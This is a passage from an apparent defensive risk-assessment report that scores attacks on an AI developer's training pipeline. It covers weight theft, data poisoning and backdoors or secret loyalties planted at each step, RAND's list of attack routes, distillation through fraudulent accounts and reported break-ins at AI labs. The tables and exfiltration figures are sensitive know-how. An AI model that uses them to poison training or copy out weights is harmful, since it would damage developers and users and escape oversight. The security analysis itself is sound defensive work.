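| Design document (10 megabytes) | 0.08 seconds | 8 seconds |

These times assume that the attacker can already read the file and that nothing interrupts the transfer. At the higher speed, the attacker could copy out the full checkpoint overnight. The lower speed is about that of a couple of high-definition video streams, so in a company of 600 people the traffic wouldn't stand out by its speed alone. The team would have to notice that it lasted almost three weeks or went to an unfamiliar address.

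RAND counts the size of leading models as an advantage for the defender, because terabytes are easier to monitor than a few pages of text. Compression removes much of that advantage, because an attacker can transfer the smaller copy out in a quarter of the time.

An attacker could copy the full checkpoint over a year by sending an average of only 0.5 megabits a second, but the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. Limits on outgoing traffic can therefore make a theft take so long that the attacker gets caught or ends up with an old model, though they don't stop someone from carrying the checkpoint out on a portable drive.

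### Many copies of one secret

Suppose a developer keeps *n* copies of its weights, and each has a small chance *p* of being stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that every copy stays safe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of losing at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being stolen, the chance that at least one is stolen is 1% for one copy, 9.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. The imaginary developer has 50 copies, 30 of them trial versions and 20 on evaluation machines, not counting backups or public servers. Its chance of losing at least one is 39.5%. Halving the risk to each copy would reduce this to 22%. Deleting 40 copies would reduce it to 9.6%, even without better protection for the other ten, and deleting files is usually cheaper than guarding them. All these chances are illustrative, since nobody has published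 figures from which to estimate them.

The copies are unlikely to be equally safe. Suppose 49 of them each have a 0.1% chance of being stolen and one, on a forgotten machine, has a 20% chance. The chance that at least one is stolen is then about 24%. Removing the forgotten copy would lower this to under 5%, while perfectly securing the other 49 would lower it only to 20%.

The formula assumes that thefts are independent, so it fails when one login opens several copies. If a single login is the only way into all 50 copies and has a 1% chance of being stolen, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is 1%, not 39.5%. But 1% is probably too low for a shared login, because a thief can steal it from any machine where it is used, including the least secure. If the developer's research sandbox has a 10% chance of a break-in and staff use the same login there, every copy has roughly a 10% chance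 of theft, however well the company guards its main store.

OpenAI had a problem of this kind in July 2026, when researchers from Hacktron AI got into its staff accounts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts*, they started at the company's public discussion forum, which ran on another firm's software. An outdated component let them take over the forum's server. The forum was linked to OpenAI's shared login system, and a flaw in that link let them pose as an employee elsewhere. They then reached the company's private code and submitted a harmless proposed change to prove they had access.

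An assessor who looked only at the forum would have found nothing worth stealing. The proposed change shows that the route was open to tampering as well as theft, although a reviewer at OpenAI might have rejected a harmful change.

### RAND's 38 routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways an attacker could get closer to a developer's weights, in nine categories. It found evidence that attackers had used most of them successfully against real systems. For a few, it relied on experts who knew of secret cases or expected the method to work soon.

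| Category | Number of routes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a known flaw in software that nobody has updated |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee; finding an exposed password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Exploiting a hidden backdoor in a login product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a wrong setting or a less secure copy |
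| AI-specific routes | 5 | Exploiting machine-learning software; imitating the model from its outputs |
| Difficult access to data or networks | 3 | Tapping a line; reading signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a small device; breaking in with weapons |
| Supply chain | 3 | Going through a supplier that holds information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or extorting staff; placing a job candidate |

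Some of these routes require few resources. RAND describes a breach at LastPass, a password manager, that began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee's copy was out of date. RAND also mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

Experts helped RAND score each route's feasibility from 1 to 5 for each of the five grades of attacker. Eight routes scored 1 for amateurs, lone professionals, crime syndicates and insiders (OC1 to OC3), but higher for the state operations in OC4 or OC5. A developer needs to deal with those eight only if it expects a serious attempt by a state.

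The experts mostly agreed about the lower grades of attacker but disagreed more about states, especially about side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from physical traces such as a machine's emissions, and about whether states have a ready supply of zero-days. Prices give a rough idea of who can afford zero-days. RAND reports that a single one sold for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. The cheapest would use up an OC2 attacker's whole budget. The most expensive would cost two and a half times an OC3 syndicate's budget, but only a quarter of an OC4 operation's.

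Each score describes a single attempt against an average technology company with only basic security, so a developer with strong defences should expect lower figures. An attack also counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even when several obstacles remain, so a score of 5 doesn't mean that the attacker will probably get the model. But attackers can try again, and the formula for copies also applies to attempts. Twenty independent attempts with a 2% chance each have a 33% chance of at least one success.

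The scores also date from 2024, and RAND warned that feasibility could change a great deal over time. Hacktron's three researchers got into OpenAI in less than 72 hours and spent under $3,000 on AI, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). Both are well within an OC2 attacker's limits. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote the code for the first break-in after an older version had failed. The researchers had an authorised version with fewer restrictions on security work, which a criminal might not get. Even so, a team that starts from the 2024 scores should probably raise them for attackers with small budgets.

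### Why know-how is harder to contain

In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same method to what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind a model. These include ways of cleaning data, designs for the model's internal structure, post-training methods and tricks for running a finished model efficiently. They found 44 routes, most carried over from the list for weights.

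Six are new. Three involve watching or listening: surveillance from outside the building, surveillance from inside it, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Two involve people, either former employees or those skilled at drawing out secrets in conversation. The sixth uses tampering to steal, by attacking the training data so that the finished model collects or reveals secrets when someone triggers it.

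Human contact, physical access, and eavesdropping or similar access to networks account for 15 of the 38 listed routes to weights, but 25 of the 44 listed routes to know-how. Part of the increase arises because the know-how list divides surveillance more finely, so the counts are only a loose guide to risk.

A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, because most staff who use a model never need to read the weights, but know-how has to reach the people who apply it. A training recipe may exist as code, as a written guide and in the memories of the engineers who developed it. If the company locks up the code, a thief can go after the guide or talk to an engineer. Outsiders can sometimes work out a technique by using the product, for instance from how quickly it answers.

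A valuable idea can be simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind most modern language models. A company therefore can't assume that its most important secrets will take the longest to copy.

Attacks through people and attacks through outside software were both rated highly feasible for every grade of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. An amateur can benefit from a careless remark as easily as a spy can. Tampering with hardware before delivery was rated much harder for attackers in the two lowest grades, who would need physical access or contacts in manufacturing.

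These ratings come from 20 specialists who answered yes or no for each route. The team combined their answers into a five-point scale, so a high rating means that many of the specialists thought a route feasible, not that it usually succeeds. An amateur may be quite likely to pick up one useful remark, but is much less likely to learn a complete training method that way.

Stolen weights give the thief a working product at once, but a stolen training method is worth little without chips, data and engineers, though the thief could sell it to somebody who has them. To anyone with those resources, the method can be worth more than any single model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a rival learning how to train models on human feedback before anyone had published the technique. The rival would have gained no model to run, but could have used the method to improve every later model it trained.

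### Leaks that became public

Few cases of stolen or leaked closed weights are publicly known. In 2024, RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited news reports about Meta's Llama model, which leaked online in March 2023, and about a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

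The public knows about both leaks because the models appeared publicly. A state that stole a model for its own use would have strong reason to hide the theft, and RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay hidden for years. If each theft had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, there would be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that the public had heard of none out of five. The short list of known cases is therefore weak evidence that the weights are safe. It isn't evidence of many secret thefts either, because the record would look much the same if there had been none.

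Theft of know-how has a longer record than theft of weights. In 2023, a hacker stole details about the design of OpenAI's AI from the company's internal messaging system. OpenAI told its staff that April, but the public learned of the breach only 15 months later, when the New York Times reported it in July 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Without the newspaper's report, the delay might have been much longer.

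Digital Trends reports that OpenAI didn't tell the FBI either, because the hacker had taken no user or partner data and OpenAI believed the culprit was a private individual with no foreign ties. By that reasoning, a company could also keep quiet about stolen weights, since they aren't customer data.

The hacker didn't reach the systems that held OpenAI's code. The Indian Express reports that the stolen details concerned GPT-4, and that OpenAI said the hacker saw only Slack channels open to the whole company. This means staff were discussing details worth stealing where everyone at the company could read them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, later gave some board members a memo he had written, titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", about the risk of Chinese infiltration.

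### The break-ins of 2026

Three months after Hacktron's intrusion at OpenAI, a security start-up called Cathedral got into Anthropic's systems. Its human researchers had tried for a few days and failed, but AI agents then got in within 12 hours through flaws in other companies' business software, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The intrusion gave access to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, some of them about Anthropic's most advanced models.

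Anthropic said Cathedral had reached only a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, and no source code or weights. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of not disclosing everything it had done.

Each company had reasons to tell the story its own way. As Infobae points out, Cathedral sells AI-based security, so an alarming report is good advertising. Anthropic's customers and future investors would prefer to hear that little happened. But Alex Stamos, a well-known security executive who reviewed the findings for the Washington Post, said that Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better. The monitoring worked to some extent, but not soon enough to stop the intruders from reading confidential messages.

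Infobae groups these two break-ins with the recorder in OpenAI's conference room and argues that every AI company is two companies. One builds models under tight security, and the other pays salaries and arranges meetings with ordinary business software. All three incidents involved the second company. A developer drawing a map therefore has good reason to include office systems, which diagrams of model training rarely show.

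The break-ins reveal little about how strong the defences around the models are, because nothing in the published accounts shows that Hacktron or Cathedral tried to take weights. Hacktron's researchers say they stopped as soon as they had proved they could get in, and Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum. Infobae therefore goes too far when it says that those defences held.

In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. That level is meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders but not major state operations. The Financial Times relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters couldn't confirm the story.

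Ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* notes that the report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models. Anthropic told the newspaper that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work. A company under heavy commercial pressure wouldn't accept such a delay lightly, so the decision is better evidence that Anthropic takes the risk seriously than any public statement would be.

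### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can imitate a model without breaking in. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually larger, model. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor can distil the same models by posing as a customer and asking a great many questions.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. That averages about 670 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could have that many, so an AI company that examined one account at a time might see nothing odd. To detect the activity, it would have to look for patterns across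 accounts, such as thousands of customers asking similar questions in the same style.

OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US congressional committee that month. It said Chinese firms were getting round its access restrictions through other companies' services, and had moved from collecting models' written reasoning to a longer process that includes cleaning the answers on a large scale. Both companies compete with the firms they accuse, and Computer Weekly notes that AI developers are themselves accused of training on other people's work without permission.

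Unlike theft of the file, distillation usually gives the rival a weaker model than the original, and the rival has to pay for its own training. It also leaves more evidence than a silent copy, because the developer has a record of every question. But the developer can't simply close this route, since the servers at step 12 are there to answer questions.

Written reasoning is especially useful to an imitator because it shows how a model reached its answer. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process let researchers from Xint move records of reasoning from one model to another, which could have made distillation cheaper. Compaction shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue it. It is not a security feature, so a team that mapped only the weight files would have missed it.

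### How quickly stolen weights lose their value

One argument against spending heavily on protecting weights is that a stolen model soon goes out of date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, matching a two-year-old model takes only an eighth of the computing power it originally took. The best downloadable models are also only months behind the closed ones, so a thief who waits long enough could get something similar for free.

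This argument works fairly well for a rival company that wants to sell the same kind of product, because a stolen model would give it a lead of perhaps a year in return for the risk of lawsuits and sanctions. It works less well for a state or criminal gang that wants to misuse the model, because a model that can help someone break into computers today will still be able to do so next year. It will be less dangerous by then only if defenders have fixed the flaws it can find, and the owners of old equipment may not have.

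A thief can also use the head start while it lasts. A rival can run the stolen weights on its own machines to generate as much training text as it likes for its next model, without needing fraudulent accounts or being monitored. An intruder who still has access when the developer finishes its next model can steal that one too, so the age of the first matters less.

Some know-how gives an advantage for a few weeks before other developers discover it independently, and some stays valuable for years. A developer that protected all of it for the same length of time would waste effort on the short-lived know-how and stop protecting the rest too early.

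Weights are most valuable to a thief before release. The copies at steps 9 to 11 of the imaginary developer's map include models that no customer has seen and no rival has had a chance to imitate, while those on the public servers are already becoming outdated. At 1 gigabit a second, a thief could copy the finished model from checkpoint storage in one night, weeks before the developer announced it.

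## Scoring and ranking the steps

There is no established standard for scoring the steps of an AI training pipeline, so the imaginary developer adapts the FDA method for food. The developer keeps its three elements and its scale of 1, 3, 5, 8 and 10, but rewrites the description of each level. Nobody has tested this adaptation at a real AI company, so the levels are working assumptions and all the scores are illustrative.

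### New descriptions for each level

The developer scores harm by what a successful attack would achieve, access by the permissions an inside attacker would need, and ability by whether the attacker could succeed unnoticed. Servings and physical access aren't suitable measures for a model, which an attacker can change from another building.

Tampering and theft have separate tables. These are the levels for tampering:

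| Score | Harm if the attack succeeds | Access for an inside attacker | Ability to succeed unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Any chosen change to the model, including a secret loyalty | Anyone can change the material without a login | Looks routine, and no later step would filter it out |
| 8 | A backdoor, or different answers for many users | One ordinary login is enough | Ordinary work probably wouldn't reveal it |
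| 5 | Bias on one subject, a bad release or weeks of wasted training | Few people can change it, or each can change only part | Ordinary work stops many attempts, but the attacker can adapt |
| 3 | One spoiled experiment | Needs exceptional permissions or a way into a running job | Ordinary work reveals most attempts |
| 1 | None | Nobody can change it | Can't work on a useful scale |

"Ordinary work" means tasks the developer has to do anyway, such as filtering spam or recording prediction errors. As in the food method, protections against attackers don't lower the score.

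For theft, the levels are:

| Score | Harm if the attack succeeds | Access for an inside attacker | Ability to succeed unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | The weights of a current or unreleased model | Anyone can read the material without a login | Copying takes seconds and looks routine |
| 8 | The weights of an older model, or most of a training method | One ordinary login is enough | Copying takes longer but resembles daily work |
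| 5 | One valuable technique or dataset | Few people can read it, or each can read only part | The amount of data would stand out unless the thief were patient |
| 3 | Material that a rival could buy or work out | Needs exceptional permissions | Copying would interrupt work or need special equipment |
| 1 | Nothing that isn't already public | Nobody can read it | No usable copy could leave |

The two harm columns measure different things, so a total of 23 for tampering isn't equivalent to 23 for theft.

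### A quick pass by type of activity

The four kinds of activity in FDA's shortcut have rough equivalents in a training pipeline:

- Bulk intake from outside: web collection and bought data (steps 1 and 2).
- Open holding, where many accounts can reach stored material: checkpoint storage and evaluation machines (steps 10 and 11).
- Small ingredients with wide influence: filtering rules, ratings, synthetic text, training code and post-training data (steps 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9).
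- Mixing: the final training set (step 6).

This pass selects ten of the twelve steps, so it barely narrows the list. It leaves out the pre-training run and the public servers. In the full scoring, those two come last for tampering, but they hold complete weights and score 23 for theft.

Unlike the FDA, an AI developer has no earlier assessments as evidence that the steps left out are safe, so it should use the quick pass only to decide which steps to discuss first.

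### Scores for tampering

The last column shows roughly how long a repair would take. It doesn't count towards the total.

| Step | Harm | Access | Ability | Total | Main reason | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Web collection | 8 | 10 | 5 | 23 | Anyone can publish a page, but filters reject most text | Months |
| 2. Bought and licensed data | 8 | 5 | 8 | 21 | Filtering is light, but each supplier controls only its own files | Months |
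| 3. Filtering code | 8 | 8 | 5 | 21 | One edit affects all the text, but a partner must supply the poison | Months |
| 4. Outside labelling | 5 | 8 | 8 | 21 | Reversed ratings look honest but slant only chosen subjects | Weeks |
| 5. Synthetic data | 10 | 5 | 8 | 23 | Few people control it, but models can write enough text for a loyalty | Weeks or months |
| 6. Mixing the data | 8 | 5 | 10 | 23 | Text added here bypasses every filter | Months |
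| 7. Training code and libraries | 10 | 8 | 8 | 26 | Many people can change it, and bad code resembles bad settings | Weeks or months |
| 8. Pre-training run: slowing it | 5 | 5 | 8 | 18 | Sabotaged machines look faulty | Weeks |
| 8. Pre-training run: editing weights directly | 10 | 3 | 3 | 16 | The weights change constantly, and crude edits raise prediction errors | Days |
| 9. Post-training run | 10 | 8 | 8 | 26 | A little data shapes most answers, and many trial versions behave oddly | Weeks |
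| 10. Checkpoint storage | 10 | 5 | 8 | 23 | A slightly retrained copy behaves much like the original | Days |
| 11. Evaluation and release approval | 5 | 8 | 8 | 21 | An extra point on a test looks like chance | Days |
| 12. Copying weights to servers | 8 | 5 | 5 | 18 | One added instruction reaches every user, but some may notice | Minutes |

The pre-training run has two rows because slowing it and editing its weights are very different attacks. The step's score is the higher of the two totals, 18.

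Only training code and the post-training run score at least 26, FDA's threshold for a significant vulnerability. No step scores 13 or below, so the team has to write a judgement on each of the other ten. In FDA's breaded-morsel example, only four of 27 steps needed such a judgement. The developer's map has fewer, broader steps, and its insiders have access to a lot, so the scores are close together.

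Repair time can help rank steps that have the same score. Web collection and checkpoint storage both score 23, but damage at web collection would take months to repair, compared with only days at checkpoint storage if the developer has a clean backup.

### Scores for theft

| Step | Harm | Access | Ability | Total | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Web collection | 1 | – | – | Removed | The text is already public |
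| 2. Bought and licensed data | 3 | 8 | 5 | 16 | A rival could buy much of it, and the files are bulky |
| 3. Filtering code | 5 | 8 | 10 | 23 | A small file shows how the developer cleans its data |
| 4. Outside labelling | 5 | 8 | 8 | 21 | Labellers have to see the answers and the judging guides |
| 5. Synthetic data | 8 | 5 | 8 | 21 | The generation servers hold last year's model |
| 6. Mixing the data | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | The recipe for the mix fits in a short file |
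| 7. Training code and libraries | 8 | 8 | 10 | 26 | Staff laptops hold most of the training method |
| 8. Pre-training run | 10 | 5 | 8 | 23 | Late temporary checkpoints are working models |
| 9. Post-training run | 10 | 8 | 8 | 26 | Researchers load complete trial versions every day |
| 10. Checkpoint storage | 10 | 8 | 8 | 26 | So many programs read the store that one more looks normal |
| 11. Evaluation and release approval | 10 | 8 | 8 | 26 | Machines with complete weights run outsiders' software |
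| 12. Copying weights to servers | 10 | 5 | 8 | 23 | Every server holds a copy, but few people administer them |

Checkpoint storage scores 8 for access here but only 5 for tampering, because many accounts can read a checkpoint and few can overwrite one.

Training code and the post-training run score 26 in both tables, and checkpoint storage scores 26 for theft and 23 for tampering. The developer should protect these three steps first. The evaluation machines also need protection because of their theft score. The team adds web collection, one of the steps that need a written judgement, because anyone can attack it as often as they like and a repair could take a long time.

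### Changing one score

Suppose an assessor argues that the post-training team compares its trial versions closely enough to catch many attacks, and lowers post-training's ability score from 8 to 5. Its total falls from 26 to 23, level with web collection, and it drops from joint first for tampering to a five-way tie for second. If another assessor raises web collection's ability score from 5 to 8, that step's total rises to 26. A disagreement of one level usually moves a total by two or three points, so assessors shouldn't give much weight to a gap of that size.

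The ranking can also depend on whether the team adds or multiplies the scores. A step that scores 10, 10 and 3 and a step that scores 8, 10 and 5 both total 23, but their products are 300 and 400, because multiplication penalises a low score more heavily. In both of the developer's tables, sums and products happen to give the same order, since all the tied steps have the same three scores arranged differently, but the orders may differ for other developers.

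### What a score of 1 can hide

An assessor who thinks nobody could precisely edit a trillion weights might give direct editing a score of 1 for ability. The FDA's rule would then remove the attack from the list, even though it scores 10 for harm.

Dropping an attack from the list because it is unlikely could be a costly mistake. Suppose one attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding in a given year and would cost the company $10 billion, which averages $10 million a year. Another has a 1 in 10 chance and would cost $50 million, which averages $5 million a year. The second would stay on the list and the first might not, even though the first costs twice as much on average.

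In a food factory, a score of 1 often reflects a lasting physical fact, such as how much contaminant an attacker would have to carry. In AI, it may reflect only what researchers have discovered so far. Before Souly and colleagues' experiment, for example, an assessor could reasonably have given web collection a 1.

The developer should therefore give a 1 only when there is nothing to take or change, as with theft of public web pages. It should also keep a separate list of attacks that score 10 for harm but 3 or less on another element, and review that list whenever relevant research appears.

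### How far assessors agree

Security staff already widely use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023). Nine months later, 59 of those users rated the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed a severity rating. The inconsistencies had more to do with unclear parts of CVSS than with the users' experience.

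Ratings in the survey's published data, *cvss main survey results*, could differ widely. Of 97 people who assessed the same website flaw, 49 rated it medium, 31 high, 11 critical and three low, while three gave it no severity. Wunder and colleagues found that 85% of users considered the system inconsistent, but 80% still considered it useful.

Raters agreed much more in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), which tested threats to a payment system for AI agents. Eight people rated 25 threats between them, including five that everyone rated. Pairs of raters placed a threat in the same severity band 92% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. But with so few threats, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.98.

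The raters in that test practised on two examples, then answered 21 detailed questions about each threat. The researchers calculated the severity band from those answers rather than asking the raters to choose it. This probably helped, and the developer could copy it by asking assessors "How many accounts can overwrite this file?" before asking for an access score.

Experts can disagree about how to score the same risk. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts judged AI responses on mental health. Their agreement on the severity and likelihood of harm was close to chance, and they disagreed most about the highest-stakes items. Much of the disagreement came from different clinical approaches, so reading the same instructions more carefully might not have removed it. A security engineer and a machine-learning researcher could disagree about a backdoor in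 the same way.

### Score separately, then compare

Hospitals face a similar problem with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which teams score how often each possible error happens, how serious it is and how hard it is to detect. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports that, at a UK centre that treats lung cancer with radiation, team members' individual scores for 17 of 34 possible errors varied by more than five points out of ten on at least one scale. The group might never have discovered this disagreement if it had met before anyone scored alone.

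*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants rate each risk anonymously and give reasons, then read each other's reasons and may revise their ratings. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with someone senior. Without it, a junior engineer at the imaginary developer might hesitate to give a 10 to a step run by the head of post-training.

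Discussion won't settle every disagreement over scores. In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026), nine physicists from different cancer centres scored 63 possible errors alone, discussed their differences and then revised their scores if they wished. They agreed more easily on severity and frequency than on whether staff would detect an error. The developer should expect the same trouble with its ability scores, which also depend on what people would notice.

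The team also needs a rule for combining the final scores. Rangel and colleagues tried a method from the car industry that gives severity the most weight. It prioritised eight of the 63 errors when they used average scores, and 38 when they used the highest score anyone had given. The developer should therefore assume the worst attacker but not automatically adopt the most pessimistic assessor's score. It could use the middle score and record the full range beside it.

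Pooling opinions makes rankings steadier. *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013) reports that 39 security experts disagreed when ranking ways to attack a system, and some small groups were much more consistent than others. The combined ranking gave clearer advice.

A steady ranking can still be wrong. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the scores of two hospital teams with three years of incident reports on the same two antibiotics. The scores did not correlate significantly with the reports. The teams also overlooked missed doses, which accounted for seven of the 22 relevant incidents. Hospital staff don't report every error, so the records are an imperfect standard, but an AI developer has even less to check its scores against.

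### Should anyone add these scores together?

The scores are ordinal, so they show the order of the levels but not the distance between them. A harm score of 10 is worse than a score of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. When the team adds the scores, it assumes that raising harm from 8 to 10 matters as much as raising access from 8 to 10. The level descriptions don't justify that assumption.

Multiplying the scores is no better. Shebl and colleagues explain that three ten-point scales can produce only 120 different products between 1 and 1,000, and that some products can arise in 24 different ways. Raising one score by a point can also change the product by very different amounts. An error scored 3, 8 and 8 has a product of 192, which rises to 256 if the first score goes up by one. An error scored 8, 3 and 8 has the same product, but the same change raises it only to 216.

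Risk matrices, the coloured grids that combine ratings of frequency and severity, have similar problems. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, notes that little research has rigorously tested whether they improve decisions, although they are popular in fields from construction to counterterrorism. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that many people assume a matrix ranks risks by their true size, which Cox showed is not always true.

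The developer can partly answer this criticism by comparing steps without adding their scores. One step clearly outranks another if it scores at least as high on every element and higher on at least one. By this test, training code and the post-training run each outrank eight of the other ten steps for tampering. The exceptions are web collection, which has a higher access score, and mixing, which has a higher ability score. The case for protecting the top two steps therefore doesn't depend much on adding the scores. This test can't settle the order of the steps tied at 23, so the team has to justify that order in words.

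### Attackers who respond to the ranking

Attackers can study a developer's defences and attack where they are weakest. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, criticise a formula that multiplies the probability of an attack by its chance of success and its consequences. In their example, an attacker who knows the defender's ranking of five possible attacks avoids the top two, which the defender has probably prepared for, and the bottom two, which look unlikely to work. The ranking itself therefore leads the attacker to choose the middle one.

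Attackers can also learn things the defender doesn't know. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%. Either would kill one million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can protect one target heavily, cutting the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, cutting them to 200,000. Plan B seems the obvious one to defend against.

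But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B will work, and switches to A if it won't. Heavy protection against B then saves an average of

0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives

Light protection against both saves

(0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) = 576,000 lives

The defender does better by spreading the protection, even though B is the better plan given what both sides know at the start.

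The developer's scores avoid part of this problem because they rate how much harm an attack could do and how easy it would be, not how likely anyone is to try it. But the developer still uses the scores to decide where to add protection. If that makes the post-training run much harder to attack, a data engineer might add poisoned text at the mixing stage instead. An engineer can also privately test which documents pass the filters, which is the kind of research in Brown and Cox's example.

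The team should therefore rescore every step after adding each major protection and leave some of its budget for lower-ranked steps. It should also keep the list of weak steps confidential. Publicising a strong protection may be useful, however. Brown and Cox point out that better-informed attackers sometimes give up because they discover that a plan they were considering wouldn't work.

### Two weak steps can make one strong attack

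Assessing each step separately can miss an attack that needs several steps. *Beyond the Mandate* demonstrates an attack in which a shop's competitor sets up a tool whose name closely resembles the real one. The false tool receives some of the shopping agents' requests, from which the competitor learns the identifiers of live transactions. The competitor then uses an identifier to obtain services reserved for other parties. The false tool grants no authority by itself, and the later request achieves nothing useful without an identifier.

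The imaginary developer has a similar pair. Web collection scores 23 and filtering code scores 21. An engineer can weaken the filters to let through comments that a partner posts online. The two attackers would need only one ordinary login between them, so the team could score the pair 8 for harm, 8 for access and 8 for ability. The total is 24, which is higher than the score for either step alone. The team can't control what strangers publish, so it adds filtering code to the list of steps to protect.

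The team can score the 66 pairs one by one, but the number of combinations grows quickly for longer chains, and twelve steps make 220 groups of three. A chain fails if any necessary link fails, so the team can concentrate on links that appear in many chains, such as the system that issues staff logins.

### Harm from subversion has no natural unit

It isn't obvious how to compare the harm from a ruined training run with the harm from a model that quietly favours one politician. A food maker can count the servings affected, but counting a model's users wouldn't be enough, because one user might be a government.

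Saeri and colleagues faced this problem when they compared 24 kinds of AI risk. Their top severity level covered more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harms such as global democratic collapse. They acknowledge that these harms may not be equivalent, and that irreversible authoritarian rule might belong at the same level as 100 million deaths. They also warn that small changes to the descriptions could move some risks across their threshold.

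The developer's ranking of outside labelling depends on how the assessor judges harm. The step scores 5 for harm because altered ratings would probably bias the model on only a few subjects. An assessor who thinks biased answers about an election are as bad as a backdoor would give it an 8, raising its total from 21 to 24 and moving it from joint seventh place to third.

That disagreement is about values, so no formula can resolve it. The developer can still make the choice explicit by writing specific examples for each level and asking senior managers whether they would find two examples at the same level equally bad. A senior manager may be one of the attackers, so people outside management should also review the answers.

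### Other ways to rank the steps

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing ordinal scores with real quantities and probability distributions. Other methods focus on how attacks connect or how attackers respond. Each corrects a weakness of scoring but requires information the developer may not have.

| Method | What it adds | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Attack graph | Routes that pass through several steps | A complete, current map of logins, machines and connections |
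| Game-theoretic model | The attacker's response to each defence | Estimates of both sides' aims, options and losses |
| Probability estimates | Losses that managers can compare with costs | Data or reliable judgements about attempts, success and damage |

An attack graph shows the positions an attacker could hold and the moves between them. For example, it could have revealed the route from OpenAI's public forum to the company's code. Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier method that combines such graphs with CVSS scores. However, a graph's accuracy depends on how well the system has been mapped.

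A game-theoretic model includes the attacker's choice. Suppose the developer can inspect either post-training or web data each week, but not both. An undetected attack would cost $10 million through post-training and $8 million through web data, and an inspection always catches it. If the developer always inspects the higher-ranked step, an attacker who knows this will choose web data and cause $8 million of damage. Now suppose the developer chooses at random and inspects post-training with probability *p*. The attacker gains nothing by preferring one step when

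10 × (1 − *p*) = 8 × *p*

This gives *p* = 5/9, or about 56%, and an expected loss of about $4.4 million, whichever step the attacker chooses. Ranking the steps alone would not show that the lower-ranked one should be inspected almost half the time. But the result depends on the two dollar figures, on perfect inspections and on an attacker who wants to do as much financial damage as possible. The last assumption doesn't fit a spy who wants to plant a secret loyalty in the AI.

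When the defender doesn't know what the attacker has learned, Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation. The defender sets out a range of plausible probabilities for each attack, then chooses the defence whose worst expected loss across those ranges is smallest. The defender doesn't need to settle on a single probability for each attack, but someone still has to decide how wide the ranges should be.

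Probability estimates would let the team compare an attack's expected cost directly with the cost of preventing it, but the estimates can be very uncertain. If an attack has a 1% to 5% chance of succeeding each year and would cost $500 million to $5 billion, the average annual loss is between $5 million and $250 million. A manager could use that range to justify almost any security budget. Saeri and colleagues describe the probabilities in their study as expert beliefs rather than measured frequencies.

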